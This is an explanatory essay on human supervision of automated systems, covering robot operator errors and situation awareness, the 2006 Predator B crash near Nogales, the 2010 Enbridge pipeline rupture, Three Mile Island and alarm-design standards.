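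They concluded that the most cost-effective way to improve the robots was to improve how people work with them, starting with ways to avoid and survive operator errors. The evidence for this priority is suggestive but incomplete, because teams volunteered their accounts and nobody tallied the falls by cause. A software bug contributed to one team's fall on the stairs, and another robot fell after misjudging the height of the ground by 4 cm. The term "operator error" also doesn't specify what the operator could see at the time, which a designer would need to know to prevent similar errors.

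A robot from the German team NimbRo became entangled in debris, and its operators struggled to free it. Operators at RoboCup had faced the same problem twelve years earlier. Driving backwards may release a robot or pull the debris tighter, depending on what has caught and where, which is why Scholtz and colleagues had recommended that robots be able to inspect their own bodies.

Atkeson's own team avoided several falls by stopping its robot early. Software estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings, and froze the robot when it was about to push itself over. During the drill task, the pause gave the operator enough time to move the robot back into balance. The Asguard rover's brake left only about 1.3 seconds, but a robot standing still on two feet can often stay upright much longer.

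Sometimes a robot has to stay safe without an operator. The same team lost its connection for at least six minutes in front of the stairs. Another robot, CHIMP, reportedly lost its connection during the driving task on the day it crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues thought CHIMP could easily have stopped by itself.

They wanted robots to have as many sensors as possible, including touch-sensitive skin and cameras on the feet, but wanted operators to see as little as possible. They suggested that the best interface might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button. Both goals can be met if software uses the extra data to catch errors before they reach the operator. But two buttons would not have freed a robot from debris, and operators across the teams also wanted to switch quickly between choosing a whole task and moving a single joint. They are most likely to need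 control of single joints during recovery.

### One operator, several robots

DARPA's later Subterranean Challenge sent groups of robots into tunnels and caves to find objects such as backpacks, drills and dummies representing survivors. One person supervised all of a team's robots, so a robot could fall while that person was looking at another. A Spot belonging to Team MARBLE slipped and fell 39 minutes and 46 seconds into one run. If a robot falls at that point in a one-hour run and can't get up, it misses the last third of the search.

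Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, measured how much a supervisor contributes. They compared 12 half-hour missions on courses in Brisbane, each with three or four robots. In six missions an operator could intervene at any time, and in the other six the robots explored by themselves. The paper describes 16 missions in total, including four earlier cave runs that they used to plan the experiment.

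| Measure | With a supervisor | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Total distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to the first find | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from a robot's detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

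Supervised robots found more, covered more ground and went longer between safety-related events. Their operators drove them directly for only about two minutes per mission. Most of the time, the operators told the robots which areas or tasks to prioritize and let them drive themselves.

Some of the advantage came from particular places where the robots got stuck. On one course, an added obstacle left a narrow gap that stopped the autonomous robots, while an operator got the supervised ones through. On the last course, all the teams covered about the same ground, and in one pair of missions the autonomous robots found all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the supervised ones. A supervisor may therefore add little until the robots reach something they can't handle.

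Operators reported more mental demand, time pressure and effort when they could intervene. They were also slower to review the objects that the robots had detected, perhaps because they were busy directing the search. But each operator did the supervised run first and then watched the autonomous one on the same day's course, so they may have reviewed objects faster the second time because they recognized them. Only two operators took part, both with long experience of the system, and a less skilled supervisor might have helped less.

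"Robots alone" is also a slight exaggeration. The operator still had to confirm every detection, and safety observers followed the robots and could press an emergency stop, for example when a robot fell. The search could continue without a fallen robot because the robots shared their maps and could take over one another's unfinished exploration. To direct the rest of the search, an operator needs to know which areas the fallen robot had not explored and whether it is blocking the way.

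### How much does an operator need to know?

A robot may need much more of its operator's attention at a narrow gap than in a flat, empty corridor. Senaratne and colleagues built their framework on the difference between required situation awareness (SA), which is what the operator needs, and actual SA, which is what the operator has. All 16 interviewees agreed that both change during a mission. Fifteen said that required SA depends on how autonomous the robot is, and 14 said that it depends on how critical or difficult the task is.

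The framework represents required situation awareness (SA) as a band, because learning something slightly early or late often does no harm. It describes five ways actual SA can differ from required SA.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | The operator realises late that a robot needs help | Two robots tried to pass each other in a narrow tunnel while the operator was busy with another screen |
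| Loss | The operator never realises it | A robot drove into a concrete ditch while the operator spent too long on a different robot |
| Inaccuracy | The operator believes something false | Operators forced a slow robot up a rocky slope, where it rolled over and broke the drone on its back |
| Incompleteness | The operator knows only part of what is needed | A drone flew backwards, and its operator understood why only after the run |
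| Excess | The operator takes in more than the task requires | Operators who were unwilling to leave tasks to the robot tried to keep track of everything |

On the rocky slope, the operators correctly saw that the robot was slow, but taking control in response did harm. They couldn't judge the terrain from the display, so they didn't know that continuing would tip the robot over. In an aircraft-parts factory, another interviewee saw that a robot had stopped moving and thought it was broken. It was still planning its next move, and the intervention disrupted the work.

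More information about the ground might have saved the robot on the slope, but it probably would not have helped in the tunnel or at the ditch, where the operators were attending to something else. Adding readings to a crowded screen could have made those two failures more likely. Nine interviewees said their interfaces lacked information they needed, and eight said unnecessary information made it harder to understand what was going on.

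There is less evidence that an operator can know too much. The interviewees gave no specific incident caused by excess SA, and the example in the table describes a general habit. Some operators who distrusted a robot did "babysit" it and lose track of the wider mission, but that harm came from knowing too little about everything else. The framework obscures this because it plots SA as a single level, although an operator can know more than necessary about one robot and too little about another.

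A designer can decide whether to show a fact by checking whether its value, calculated as in the quarry example, exceeds the value of the attention needed to read it. The ground under a struggling robot would usually be worth showing. Software should monitor the joint temperatures of a robot that is working normally, but they would usually not be worth showing to the operator.

Alerts can help by directing attention, and 11 interviewees described sounds that prompted them to look at a robot. Some warned that people start to ignore alerts when there are too many. Others wanted short spoken messages instead of beeps, such as "low battery going home". That message gives the cause and what the robot will do next, so the operator may not need to look.

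Operators can also reduce how much they need to know. Some stopped one robot while they dealt with another. An artist who worked beside a large robot ran it at 25% speed when they felt they didn't know enough. Both methods slow the work, but an operator can use them without knowing which fact is missing.

### What experience changes

A supervisor who sees a robot stop has to decide how long to wait before stepping in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) compared how 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics and five experienced operators made this decision. Each participant watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could help it once per tunnel by marking a point for it to drive to. Everyone saw the same recorded behaviour until they intervened, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward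 to measure how much ground the robot covered.

Novices stepped in earlier than the others, often when the robot paused or came close to a wall. Experienced operators gave it more time to free itself, then directed it away from the trouble. In one tunnel, novices and people with some knowledge sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising that it would struggle there.

Overall, the robot covered more ground with help from experienced operators or people with some knowledge than it did alone. Help from novices made no statistically significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot had little trouble until near the end and did better alone than with any group's help.

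The novices did not seem to know that their help was less useful. On a ten-point scale, they rated their confidence at 7.0 on average, compared with 6.8 for experienced operators and 4.2 for people with some knowledge. Only 19 of the 27 participants gave ratings, so the exact figures mean little. But Endsley and Jones considered the novices' combination of high confidence and poor understanding the most dangerous.

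The experiment may exaggerate the benefit of patience. Participants could help only once in each tunnel, so anyone who acted early could not correct a mistake, whereas a real operator could. The analysis also appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four. This makes the differences between the groups look more certain than they are, especially with only five experienced operators.

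Most participants preferred that the robot request help rather than leave them to notice the problem themselves. With a request, novices would know when to act, but they would still have to choose where to send the robot, which they also did poorly. One person whom Senaratne and colleagues interviewed imagined a more useful request, in which the robot reports that it has already failed once to cross a piece of ground and asks whether to try again. The robot would do something else while it waited for an answer.

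## The Predator B crash near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006

In April 2006 a pilot in Arizona lost a Predator B because he didn't realise that its engine had stopped, and he chose a recovery that needed the engine. General Atomics built and flew the remotely piloted aircraft, which had a 66-foot wingspan, for US Customs and Border Protection. It took off from an army airfield at Sierra Vista on the evening of 24 April to patrol the southern border. At about 03:50 the next morning it hit a desert hillside near Nogales, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

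The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had never investigated the crash of an uncrewed aircraft before this one. Its *Brief of Accident* (2007) reconstructs the flight from interviews and telemetry, the readings the aircraft transmitted to the ground.

### One lever, two jobs

The crew worked in a ground control station with two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent operated the aircraft's camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could transfer control to the second.

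In a crewed cockpit, the left and right controls do the same things. On the Predator B, as Concannon and Worrells, in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System*, point out, identical controls had different functions depending on the role of the console. One of them, the condition lever, worked like this:

| Position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera console |
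|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve, so the engine can run | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, which stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind, with the engine off | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, which was sensible for a camera. But as soon as their console switched to flying the aircraft, a lever in that position cut off the fuel without anyone touching it.

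In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues call what followed mode confusion. A mode is a system state that determines what the controls do. Mode confusion occurs when a person overlooks which mode the system is in and the system does something unexpected.

### Two minutes at the second console

The accident pilot took over from a colleague at 03:00. Soon afterwards the lower screen on his console went blank, then came back with frozen readings. He decided to move to the second console, and the Border Patrol agent got up and left the station.

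The checklist for the switch has five items. The first two are to turn on the stability system and set the ignition to "hot", and the pilot told investigators he had checked both. The third is to match the levers that stop the engine and feather the propeller, which he didn't do. He said he was in a hurry and hadn't used the checklist.

The telemetry recorded what happened next.

| Time | Event |
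|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | The lever is in the stop position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on the console's lower display |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 03:33:48 | A speed warning appears, and the aircraft pitches up, then down |
| 03:34:11 | The aircraft starts a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | All telemetry and video stop |

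The pilot noticed that the aircraft wasn't holding its altitude, but he didn't know why. An avionics technician in the station remembered him saying that the second console had locked up too. To fix the problem, they agreed to switch off the ground data terminal, which carried the radio link to the aircraft, and the technician did so. Each man described this as his own idea. The NTSB doesn't give a time for the shutdown, but it was presumably close to the end of the telemetry.

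An instructor whom the pilot had phoned came in shortly afterwards, looked at the console and pointed out that the controls were in the wrong positions. By then the aircraft was descending below the line of sight that its radio link needed, and neither this station nor a mobile one nearby could reach it.

### Why cutting the link was the wrong recovery

Switching off a working link made sense if both consoles had frozen, because a Predator B that stops receiving commands automatically flies a stored route, called the lost-link profile, until somebody restores contact. It normally turns to a set heading, goes to full power and climbs for 51 seconds. Then it flies to a point 2.5 nautical miles away at a set altitude and continues round the rest of the route. The profile keeps the aircraft high enough for radio contact and gives the crew time to repair a console or move to another.

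With the engine stopped, the aircraft could follow the route but couldn't climb or stay up. Cutting the link also left the crew unable to restart the engine, because only the ground station could reopen the fuel valve, which the aircraft's own software could not control. The aircraft had shut down its backup satellite link to save the battery once the engine stopped driving the generator. The automatic ignition also depended on the satellite link. Carrigan and colleagues describe this as a single point of failure, because losing the engine disabled the system meant to relight it.

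To recover, the pilot needed to push the lever forward and restart the engine. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to do this if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. A crew had done so in July 2004, after a change of operating positions cut off the fuel to an Altair, a very similar aircraft, and its engine stopped.

Even if the console had been locked, checking the lever first would have delayed the crew by only a few seconds. Moving it would probably have had no effect, and they could still have cut the link afterward. Instead, they cut the link first, although that was harder to reverse than moving the lever.

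The profile was also flawed. The accident pilot expected a climb to 15,000 feet, but the pilot who set up the flight had entered 9,000. An aircraft already above its set altitude skips the climb, so this one would probably have descended even with a working engine. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to Customs and Border Protection, argues that a higher setting would have kept the aircraft up and improved the chance of regaining contact. That is true when only the link is lost, but this aircraft had also lost engine power, so no setting could have kept it up.

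The diagnosis then misled people outside the station. At about 03:40 the pilot told air traffic control that he had lost the data link, which the crew had just cut. According to the NTSB's second letter, *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the controllers expected the aircraft to fly home by itself, as earlier ones with lost links had done. A supervisor waited about 45 minutes to hear that it had landed. Nobody declared an emergency, and the controllers didn't know where the aircraft was for nearly three hours. They couldn't see its altitude either, because the transponder that reports it had shut down with the satellite link.

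### The warnings in the control station

The engine-out warning was accurate. It appeared four seconds after the transfer and stayed on the screen for about two minutes, until the telemetry ended. If the pilot had taken it in, they could have ruled out any recovery that depended on engine power. But it was one of several highlighted messages on a crowded display that didn't rank them by urgency.

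The first console usually showed engine readings on its upper screen too, where they turned red when they fell too low. The second console's upper screen usually didn't show them, because a camera operator has no use for them. When the second console became the flying console, its levers changed function, but its upper screen still didn't show the engine readings.

The station also sounded an alarm, but it used the same tone for every warning, so a listener could tell that something was wrong but not what. The technician heard it and thought it meant they had lost the satellite link. He was probably right, but he did not realize that the aircraft had dropped the link because its engine had stopped. A pilot on board would have had other clues, such as the sound of the engine dying away.

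The steps can be placed at the three levels of SA as follows.

| Step | What the person knew or missed | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The first console froze | The pilot noticed and understood that he had to fly from somewhere else | 1 and 2, both sound |
| He moved to the second console | He didn't check the lever | 1, failure to monitor |
| He transferred control | He didn't foresee that this would close the fuel valve | 3 |
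| The engine-out warning appeared | He apparently didn't notice it among the others | 1, data hard to detect |
| The tone sounded | The technician heard it but misread its cause | 2 |
| The aircraft lost altitude | The pilot noticed but couldn't explain it | 2 |
| The crew cut the link | They expected the aircraft to climb | 3, following from the error at 2 |

Under the coding rule in the German hospital study, which records only the most basic level, all of this would count as one perception error. That would be a poor guide for a designer, because after the unchecked lever stopped the engine, the crew still had about two minutes in which a correct diagnosis could have saved the aircraft.

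### What would have separated the two diagnoses

The pilot had to distinguish a locked console from a stopped engine. In either case, the aircraft may not respond as expected, and the blank upper screen made a lockup more plausible. The system gave no message when a console locked up, so pilots had to infer it from readings that had stopped changing or changed too slowly.

If the pilot saw the altitude falling on the second console, at least part of that console was still working, because a frozen screen can't show a change. This didn't prove that the whole console was working, since a lockup could freeze some readings and not others. It was also a lot to work out in two minutes at night.

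Showing how long ago each reading arrived would have been a simple way to settle the question. The pilot could then have ruled out a fault in the second console, but still wouldn't have known why the aircraft was descending. A distinctive engine-out sound, or a spoken "engine out", would have helped more, because the pilot would have known that the lost-link profile couldn't fix the problem. But the pilot still wouldn't have known why the engine had stopped, and so what to do next. The pilot could open a closed valve, but would have to look for somewhere to glide if the tank was empty or a part had broken.

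The most useful message would have been something like "fuel cut off: condition lever at stop", which contains both the cause and the recovery. It would have needed no new sensor, since the telemetry recorded the lever's position within a second of the transfer. The NTSB made a less specific recommendation for adequate visual and audible indications of engine failures and console lockups, in order of urgency.

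### Pilot, checklist or lever?

The NTSB gave two probable causes: the pilot's failure to use the checklist when he switched consoles, and the absence of a flight instructor from the control station. The contributing factors it listed were the repeated and unresolved lockups, inadequate maintenance by the manufacturer, and inadequate oversight by Customs and Border Protection.

The pilot had 519 hours on the Predator A but only 27 on the Predator B, which has a more complex engine. The Predator A had no condition lever to match between consoles, so flying it had not given him the habit of checking one. Five training events were missing from his record, including handovers on the ground and in the air, and the NTSB found no record of specific training in switching consoles. He had no simulator to practise on. A trainee official had approved him verbally, on condition that an instructor was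 in the station, but the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp. Ten days after the crash, the Air Force representative who reviewed his training refused to approve him.

The checklist also called for a second person at the controls. Customs and Border Protection expected the technician to act as co-pilot during a switch, but the technician didn't do so.

A log in the station listed 16 lockups since December 2005, and two more delayed the accident flight's departure. The technician swapped the main processor cards between the consoles, both consoles then worked, and the aircraft took off. The NTSB objected that a swap like this may just move the fault to the backup. It couldn't reproduce the lockups in later tests, so their cause remained unknown.

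Carrigan and colleagues argue that the NTSB concentrated on the operators' errors and overlooked the organisations behind them. This is unfair to the investigation, because in the letters the NTSB criticises the oversight, the maintenance and the lack of a system safety assessment at length. It also states that giving one lever two functions can create an unsafe condition. But the argument fits the formal statement of cause, which mentions neither the lever nor the warnings, even as contributing factors.

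Using the checklist would have prevented this crash, and an attentive instructor probably would have too. I would still give more weight to the console's design, because people skip steps when they are rushed, and a console that freezes in flight makes a pilot rush. The 2004 shutdown had already shown that somebody else could make much the same mistake. A lock that blocks the transfer while the two consoles' levers are in different positions works even if the pilot has forgotten the checklist, and Carrigan and colleagues recommend one along with a warning. The lock would need an override, though, because a frozen first console might also report its lever positions wrongly.

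### What changed afterwards

The NTSB issued 22 recommendations, 17 to Customs and Border Protection and five to the FAA. Besides the warnings, it asked for protection against accidental shutdowns, a way to restart the engine without the line-of-sight link, and a transponder that keeps working when the engine stops. By October 2007 there was a proposal to block transfers between mismatched consoles, but the NTSB couldn't assess it because the agency and General Atomics hadn't released the details.

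Concannon and Worrells report that General Atomics later changed the hardware and software to eliminate accidental shutdowns. In 2012 they surveyed pilots and sensor operators of the company's aircraft and received 39 usable responses.

| Statement about the crew member's own system or employer | Agree | Undecided | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has measures against accidental engine shutdown | 34 | 2 | 3 |
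| It can restart the engine without a link to the ground | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| Visual warnings of critical faults are adequate | 28 | 5 | 6 |
| Audible warnings of critical faults are adequate | 24 | 7 | 8 |
| The employer has taken adequate steps against console lockups | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| The controls reflect modern human factors engineering | 13 | 5 | 21 |

These are opinions rather than tests of the equipment, and both Concannon and six of the people who answered worked for General Atomics. Even so, the crews had more confidence in the protection against shutdowns than in the warnings, and most thought the controls were still poorly designed.

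Similar errors recurred on military aircraft. In December 2012 an MQ-9, the military version of the Predator B, crashed in Nevada after its control console was set up wrongly during conversion from another aircraft type. The pilot had skipped the checklists that would have exposed the mistake. According to the U.S. Air Force, the throttle commanded reverse thrust at every position except fully forward, and the pilot did not recognise this and stalled the aircraft.

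A crash in March 2016 resembled the one near Nogales even more closely. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) describes an MQ-1B Predator whose first console locked up just as the data link dropped out. The crew switched to the second console, where the throttle was at idle. The link came back, but about five seconds later the half of the link that carried readings to the ground failed again. The crew concluded that the link had failed in both directions and that the aircraft was flying its emergency route. But the aircraft was still receiving commands from the second console, including the idle throttle setting, and it descended until it hit the ground.

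This time an instructor had made an unscheduled visit to the station and joined the crew, and the investigator found that his presence added to the confusion. The investigator also found that the emergency checklists were unclear, and that one cause of the crash was the lack of any readily noticeable sign that the aircraft was still receiving commands.

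## The Enbridge pipeline rupture of 2010

In July 2010, Line 6B, a 30-inch oil pipeline that crosses Michigan, burst near the town of Marshall. Controllers at the Canadian company Enbridge, who ran the line from Edmonton, Alberta, took the alarms for column separation, a gap of vapour in the oil, and twice restarted the pumps. They had a whole night to find the right diagnosis, compared with minutes for the Predator crews, but kept the wrong one through two changes of shift. They learned of the spill from a gas utility worker more than 17 hours after the rupture.

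### From the rupture to the phone call

The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). All times are Michigan time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 5:55 p.m. | A planned ten-hour shutdown begins |
| 5:58 p.m. | The pipe bursts 0.6 miles beyond the Marshall pump station, which shuts itself down |
| 6:03 p.m. | A leak alarm appears in Edmonton |
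| 6:05 p.m. | An analyst attributes the alarm to column separation |
| 8:00–8:30 p.m. | The second shift takes over |
| 9:25 p.m. | A resident calls 911 about a strong smell of gas or oil |
| 26 July, 4:04–5:03 a.m. | First restart |
| 7:20–7:52 a.m. | Second restart |
| 8:00–8:30 a.m. | The third shift takes over |
| 10:16 a.m. | A regional manager decides against sending anyone to walk the line and approves a third restart |
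| 11:17 a.m. | The gas utility worker phones Edmonton |
| 11:18 a.m. | Controllers close valves on both sides of the break |

Enbridge put the spill at 843,444 gallons. The NTSB estimated from flow meters that the company had pumped in 683,436 gallons during the two restarts, equal to 81% of that total. The true share may be lower, because some of the oil may have refilled pipe that had drained overnight, and the spill may have been larger than Enbridge said. By April 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that clean-up crews had recovered about 1.2 million gallons of oil. If that figure is right, the restarts account for at most 57% of the spill, though they still made it far worse. By July 2012 the clean-up had cost over $767 million.

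### Why a rupture looks like a gap

Oil turns to vapour when its pressure falls low enough. In a pipeline this usually happens at the top of a hill, where the pressure is lowest, and often after a shutdown, when oil drains towards lower ground. The vapour forms a gap in the oil. When the pumps restart, the new oil has to fill the gap before it can move the oil beyond it or raise the pressure there. Until then, the controllers see low pressure and more oil going in than coming out.

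A rupture produces the same two readings, because oil escapes through the hole. Enbridge's leak-detection software, the Material Balance System, compared measured flows with expected flows. It raised an alarm when about 50 cubic metres went missing in five minutes, 100 in twenty minutes or 300 in two hours. An alarm based on these thresholds indicates the size of an imbalance but not where the oil went.

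The software also assumed a pipe full of liquid, so its results became unreliable once vapour formed, as happens when a large rupture empties part of the pipe. The analysts may therefore have been right that there was a gap in the oil at Marshall. "Column separation" described the state of the oil, but the controllers treated it as the cause.

Several observations could have distinguished the two causes. The easiest to check was the pressure record from the shutdown. Less than a minute before the break, the controller had raised the pressure setting at a downstream valve in Stockbridge from 50 to 200 psi. With the pipe intact and the oil at rest, the pressure at Marshall should then have been slightly above 200 psi, because Marshall lies 30 feet lower. Instead, it fell abruptly to zero and stayed there.

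The location was also suspicious. The ground around Marshall is nearly flat, and the nearest notable rise, about 100 feet, was 13 miles further on. Line 6B had set off three column-separation alarms in the previous year, none of them near Marshall.

By 5 a.m. the controllers had a third clue, the volume of missing oil. Unlike a hole, a gap can take in only a limited amount of oil. The NTSB's *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) Group Chairman Factual* (2012), a record of the calls in the control centre, shows that staff believed that about 632 cubic metres had drained away. They had pumped in about 1,600 and received about 270 at the far end, which left about 1,330 missing, more than twice the size of the supposed gap.

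The analyst on duty suggested that the rest had gone into "line pack", the extra oil that a pipe holds under pressure. A rough calculation shows that this effect was too small. The 137 miles of pipe he mentioned hold about 97,000 cubic metres. Raising the pressure by 400 psi would compress the oil by about 0.18% and stretch the steel enough to add another 0.16%, making room for about 330 cubic metres. The gap and the packing together would take in about 960 cubic metres, leaving 370 unexplained. The actual packing would have been smaller still, because the pressure had not risen by nearly 400 psi along the whole line. The difference between oil in and oil out was 83%, and under Enbridge's own procedure staff were to treat anything above 10% as a confirmed leak.

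### How the first explanation absorbed the evidence

Psychologists call it fixation when people keep their first diagnosis and fit later evidence to it. The control room staff in Edmonton explained each new fact in a way that was plausible on its own.

| What the staff learned | How they explained it | Why a rupture also fitted |
|---|---|---|
| The leak alarm cleared soon after the shutdown | The shutdown had caused it | The alarm clears when the oil stops moving, even if there is a leak |
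| Leak alarms returned at each restart | Vapour had made the software unreliable | A rupture sets off the alarms and also lets vapour form |
| Pressure at Marshall stayed below 5 psi | The line had drained, and the pumps at Niles, upstream, were out of use | Oil escapes before the pressure can build |
| Most of the oil pumped in did not come out | It was filling the line | It was spilling |
| An electrician found no oil at the Marshall station | There was no leak there | The break was 0.6 miles away |
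| Nobody had phoned Enbridge | Someone would have noticed a rupture | Residents had phoned 911 instead |

Staff raised the right diagnosis, a leak, several times that night, but nobody decided in advance what result would make them accept it. Twenty minutes into the first restart, the controller told a colleague that either the line had drained or it was leaking, "one of the two". The operator at the receiving terminal in Sarnia told investigators that he had suggested a leak to the shift leads and the analyst, who dismissed it. The on-call supervisor also named a leak as one of two possibilities, then approved another restart attempt.

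The analyst's advice made this harder. His written procedure required him to report that the software was unreliable when vapour was present and to leave the decision to the controller. When a shift lead asked whether the alarm was valid, he called it "false". His answer implied that there was no leak, but an unreliable alarm is not evidence either way. The staff's reasoning was also circular, because they used column separation to dismiss the alarms that might have made them question that explanation.

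Column separation was a reasonable first guess. The analyst said that it accounted for three out of five calls in a typical shift, and it had become more common on Line 6B since Enbridge lowered the line's pressure in 2009. The Niles pumps were out of use for an inspection, and nobody had updated the leak software to reflect this before the first restart. The first leak alarms pointed to the section upstream of Marshall, although the break was just downstream. The guess became much less reasonable when an hour of pumping failed to fill the gap.

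The best evidence was lost at the first change of shift. Enbridge required staff to exchange certain information at a shift change but not to write it down. The outgoing controller said he had told his replacement about the alarms, but the replacement denied this. During the night, one shift lead looked back through the pressure records, but only to 4 a.m., when the first restart began. By then the pressure had been zero for ten hours, which was consistent with a drained line. The controller was also running three other pipelines and assumed that somebody else had checked further back.

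The third shift also inherited the diagnosis, but its controller questioned the missing volume and found the sudden drop in the previous evening's records. A shift lead then asked the regional manager in Chicago about sending people to check the pipeline on either side of Marshall. The manager wasn't convinced, because nobody had called and the weather was good enough for someone to notice a spill.

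There had been several calls to 911. Firefighters had searched with gas detectors, found no gas and gone home, and the dispatcher told later callers that the fire department had already looked into it. The NTSB fairly finds that Enbridge's staff took the lack of reports reaching them as evidence that the pipe was intact. It also finds no evidence that anyone in the control centre sought confirmation from people near Marshall. This second finding is a little harsh, because the NTSB's own record of calls shows that a shift lead asked the electrician at 9:49 a.m. whether he had seen anything, although the answer covered only the station. A call to the local emergency services would have been more useful.

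### The ten-minute rule

Pumping is the right response to column separation because higher pressure closes the gap, but if the pipeline has ruptured, pumping adds to the spill. Pressure should rise once a gap has filled, so a failure to rise suggests a rupture. When the pressure didn't rise, the staff instead concluded that they needed more pumping power and tried to start extra pumps.

Enbridge had a rule against this, adopted after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota. The same control centre had misread that rupture as column separation and instrument error, and had pumped for over an hour while 1.7 million gallons escaped. The rule told controllers to shut down and isolate a line if they could not explain abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes. This is a good rule when the diagnosis is uncertain, because shutting down limits the spill if the line has ruptured and does little harm if the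 problem is only column separation. During the 2010 restarts the pumps moved about 7,500 gallons a minute, so stopping the first restart after ten minutes would have limited the amount it pumped to about 75,000 gallons.

The rule failed partly because the controller was already shutting the line down on the first evening, so it required no further action. A separate procedure should have made up for this. It required the shift lead to alert field staff if three signs of a leak appeared, from a list including a sudden drop in pressure, a pump station shutting itself down and a leak alarm. These three had all appeared by 6:03 p.m., but some of the alarms cleared within seconds, and nobody counted the signs together.

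During the first restart, staff used a draft procedure that started the ten-minute clock only after an estimated time for filling the gap. A colleague had used it earlier that year on a line that Enbridge had deliberately drained into storage tanks, so the controllers knew why the pipe was empty. At Marshall they were guessing, and the draft let them keep pumping on the basis of that guess. Under the approved procedure for suspected column separation, someone would have looked for a leak before any restart. By calling the alarm false, the staff moved to another procedure, which allowed them to resume normal operation.

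One controller told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit. The NTSB compares this with the space shuttle Challenger accident, where engineers had come to accept departures from the rules because earlier ones had done no harm. That probably happened in Edmonton too, since most gaps close if the pumps run long enough. But the rule was always going to be hard to follow, because each unnecessary shutdown has a visible cost, while a shutdown that prevents a spill looks the same as an unnecessary one until somebody inspects the pipe.

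But shutting down the pipeline to inspect it would have cost far less than restarting it with a rupture. Suppose shutting it down and inspecting it on foot would have cost $500,000, and the restarts added $300 million to the clean-up (both figures are invented). The inspection would have been worthwhile if the chance of a rupture was greater than one in 600.

### Three Mile Island

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made a similar mistake in March 1979. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours.

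As at Marshall, vapour made the readings misleading. The falling pressure let water in the reactor boil, and the steam pushed water up into the tank where the operators measured the level. They saw a high level, thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency cooling water. Like Enbridge's controllers, who added liquid to a leaking system, they did what would have suited the problem they mistakenly thought they had. About half the reactor core melted. A supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift stopped the leak by having a backup valve closed.

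A sensor on the valve itself would have corrected the first error. In Edmonton, the staff needed to know what the pressure readings meant. Better pressure sensors would not have helped them, because Line 6B's sensors were working and showed the real pressure.

### Alarm floods and alarm standards

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Engineers call this an alarm flood, a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. A common threshold is more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. In 1994, two operators at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion. Floods happen because one fault disturbs many connected readings, each with its own alarm limit.

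The controller in Edmonton received at least 11 alarms from Line 6B in the five minutes after the rupture, just enough to count as an alarm flood. All of them used the same sound, as on the Predator's console. This may explain why he missed the pattern that evening, but not why several people still missed it the next morning, when they spent hours discussing the same few alarms.

Three documents now guide the design of industrial alarms. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of equipment users, ISA-18.2 is an American standard, and IEC 62682 is an international standard based largely on ISA-18.2. They recommend an average of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator, and little time in alarm floods. Most importantly, they require every alarm to call for a timely response from the operator. If there is nothing to do, the message belongs in a log. For each alarm, designers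 must record the likely causes, the right response, the time available and what happens if nobody responds. They then set its priority from the consequences and the time available.

This process removes a lot of noise, and it would show that a message like "robot tipped" is unfinished, since nobody could fill in the response. It works less well when one alarm has several causes that need opposite responses. A designer who writes "increase the pressure" or "stop pumping" next to a leak alarm is assuming a particular cause. Enbridge already had written responses to its leak alarms, and they depended on whether the analyst thought the alarm was real.

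For such alarms, the defined response must be safe under every likely cause or help staff identify the cause. Stopping the pumps, checking pressure readings back to the last normal one and sending someone to the line does both. This works only if people follow the procedure even when nine out of ten alarms turn out to be harmless. Before the accident, *Computational Pipeline Monitoring for Liquids*, the American Petroleum Institute's guidance on leak detection, warned that too many alarms breed complacency and advised staff to evaluate each alarm individually instead of assuming its usual cause.

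A common way to reduce alarm floods is to suppress alarms that are normal in a particular state of the plant, such as low pressure during a shutdown, but this can also hide evidence. Line 6B burst in the last minute of a shutdown, so a simple filter of this kind could have removed some of the alarms that pointed to the rupture. A safer filter would group the alarms and display them together, because falling pressure, a station shutdown and a leak alarm are more informative together than separately.

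After the accident, Enbridge introduced written handovers, banned staff from overriding approved procedures and added flow meters to narrow down where oil was going missing. It also told analysts to report only whether a leak alarm was valid. This rule stops analysts from directing a restart, but it also stops them from reporting that the software could not establish whether the alarm was valid, which is the answer the evidence at Marshall supported for most of the night. In 2013, Canada's pipeline regulator was still ordering the company to fix problems in the Edmonton control room (National Energy Board, 2013).

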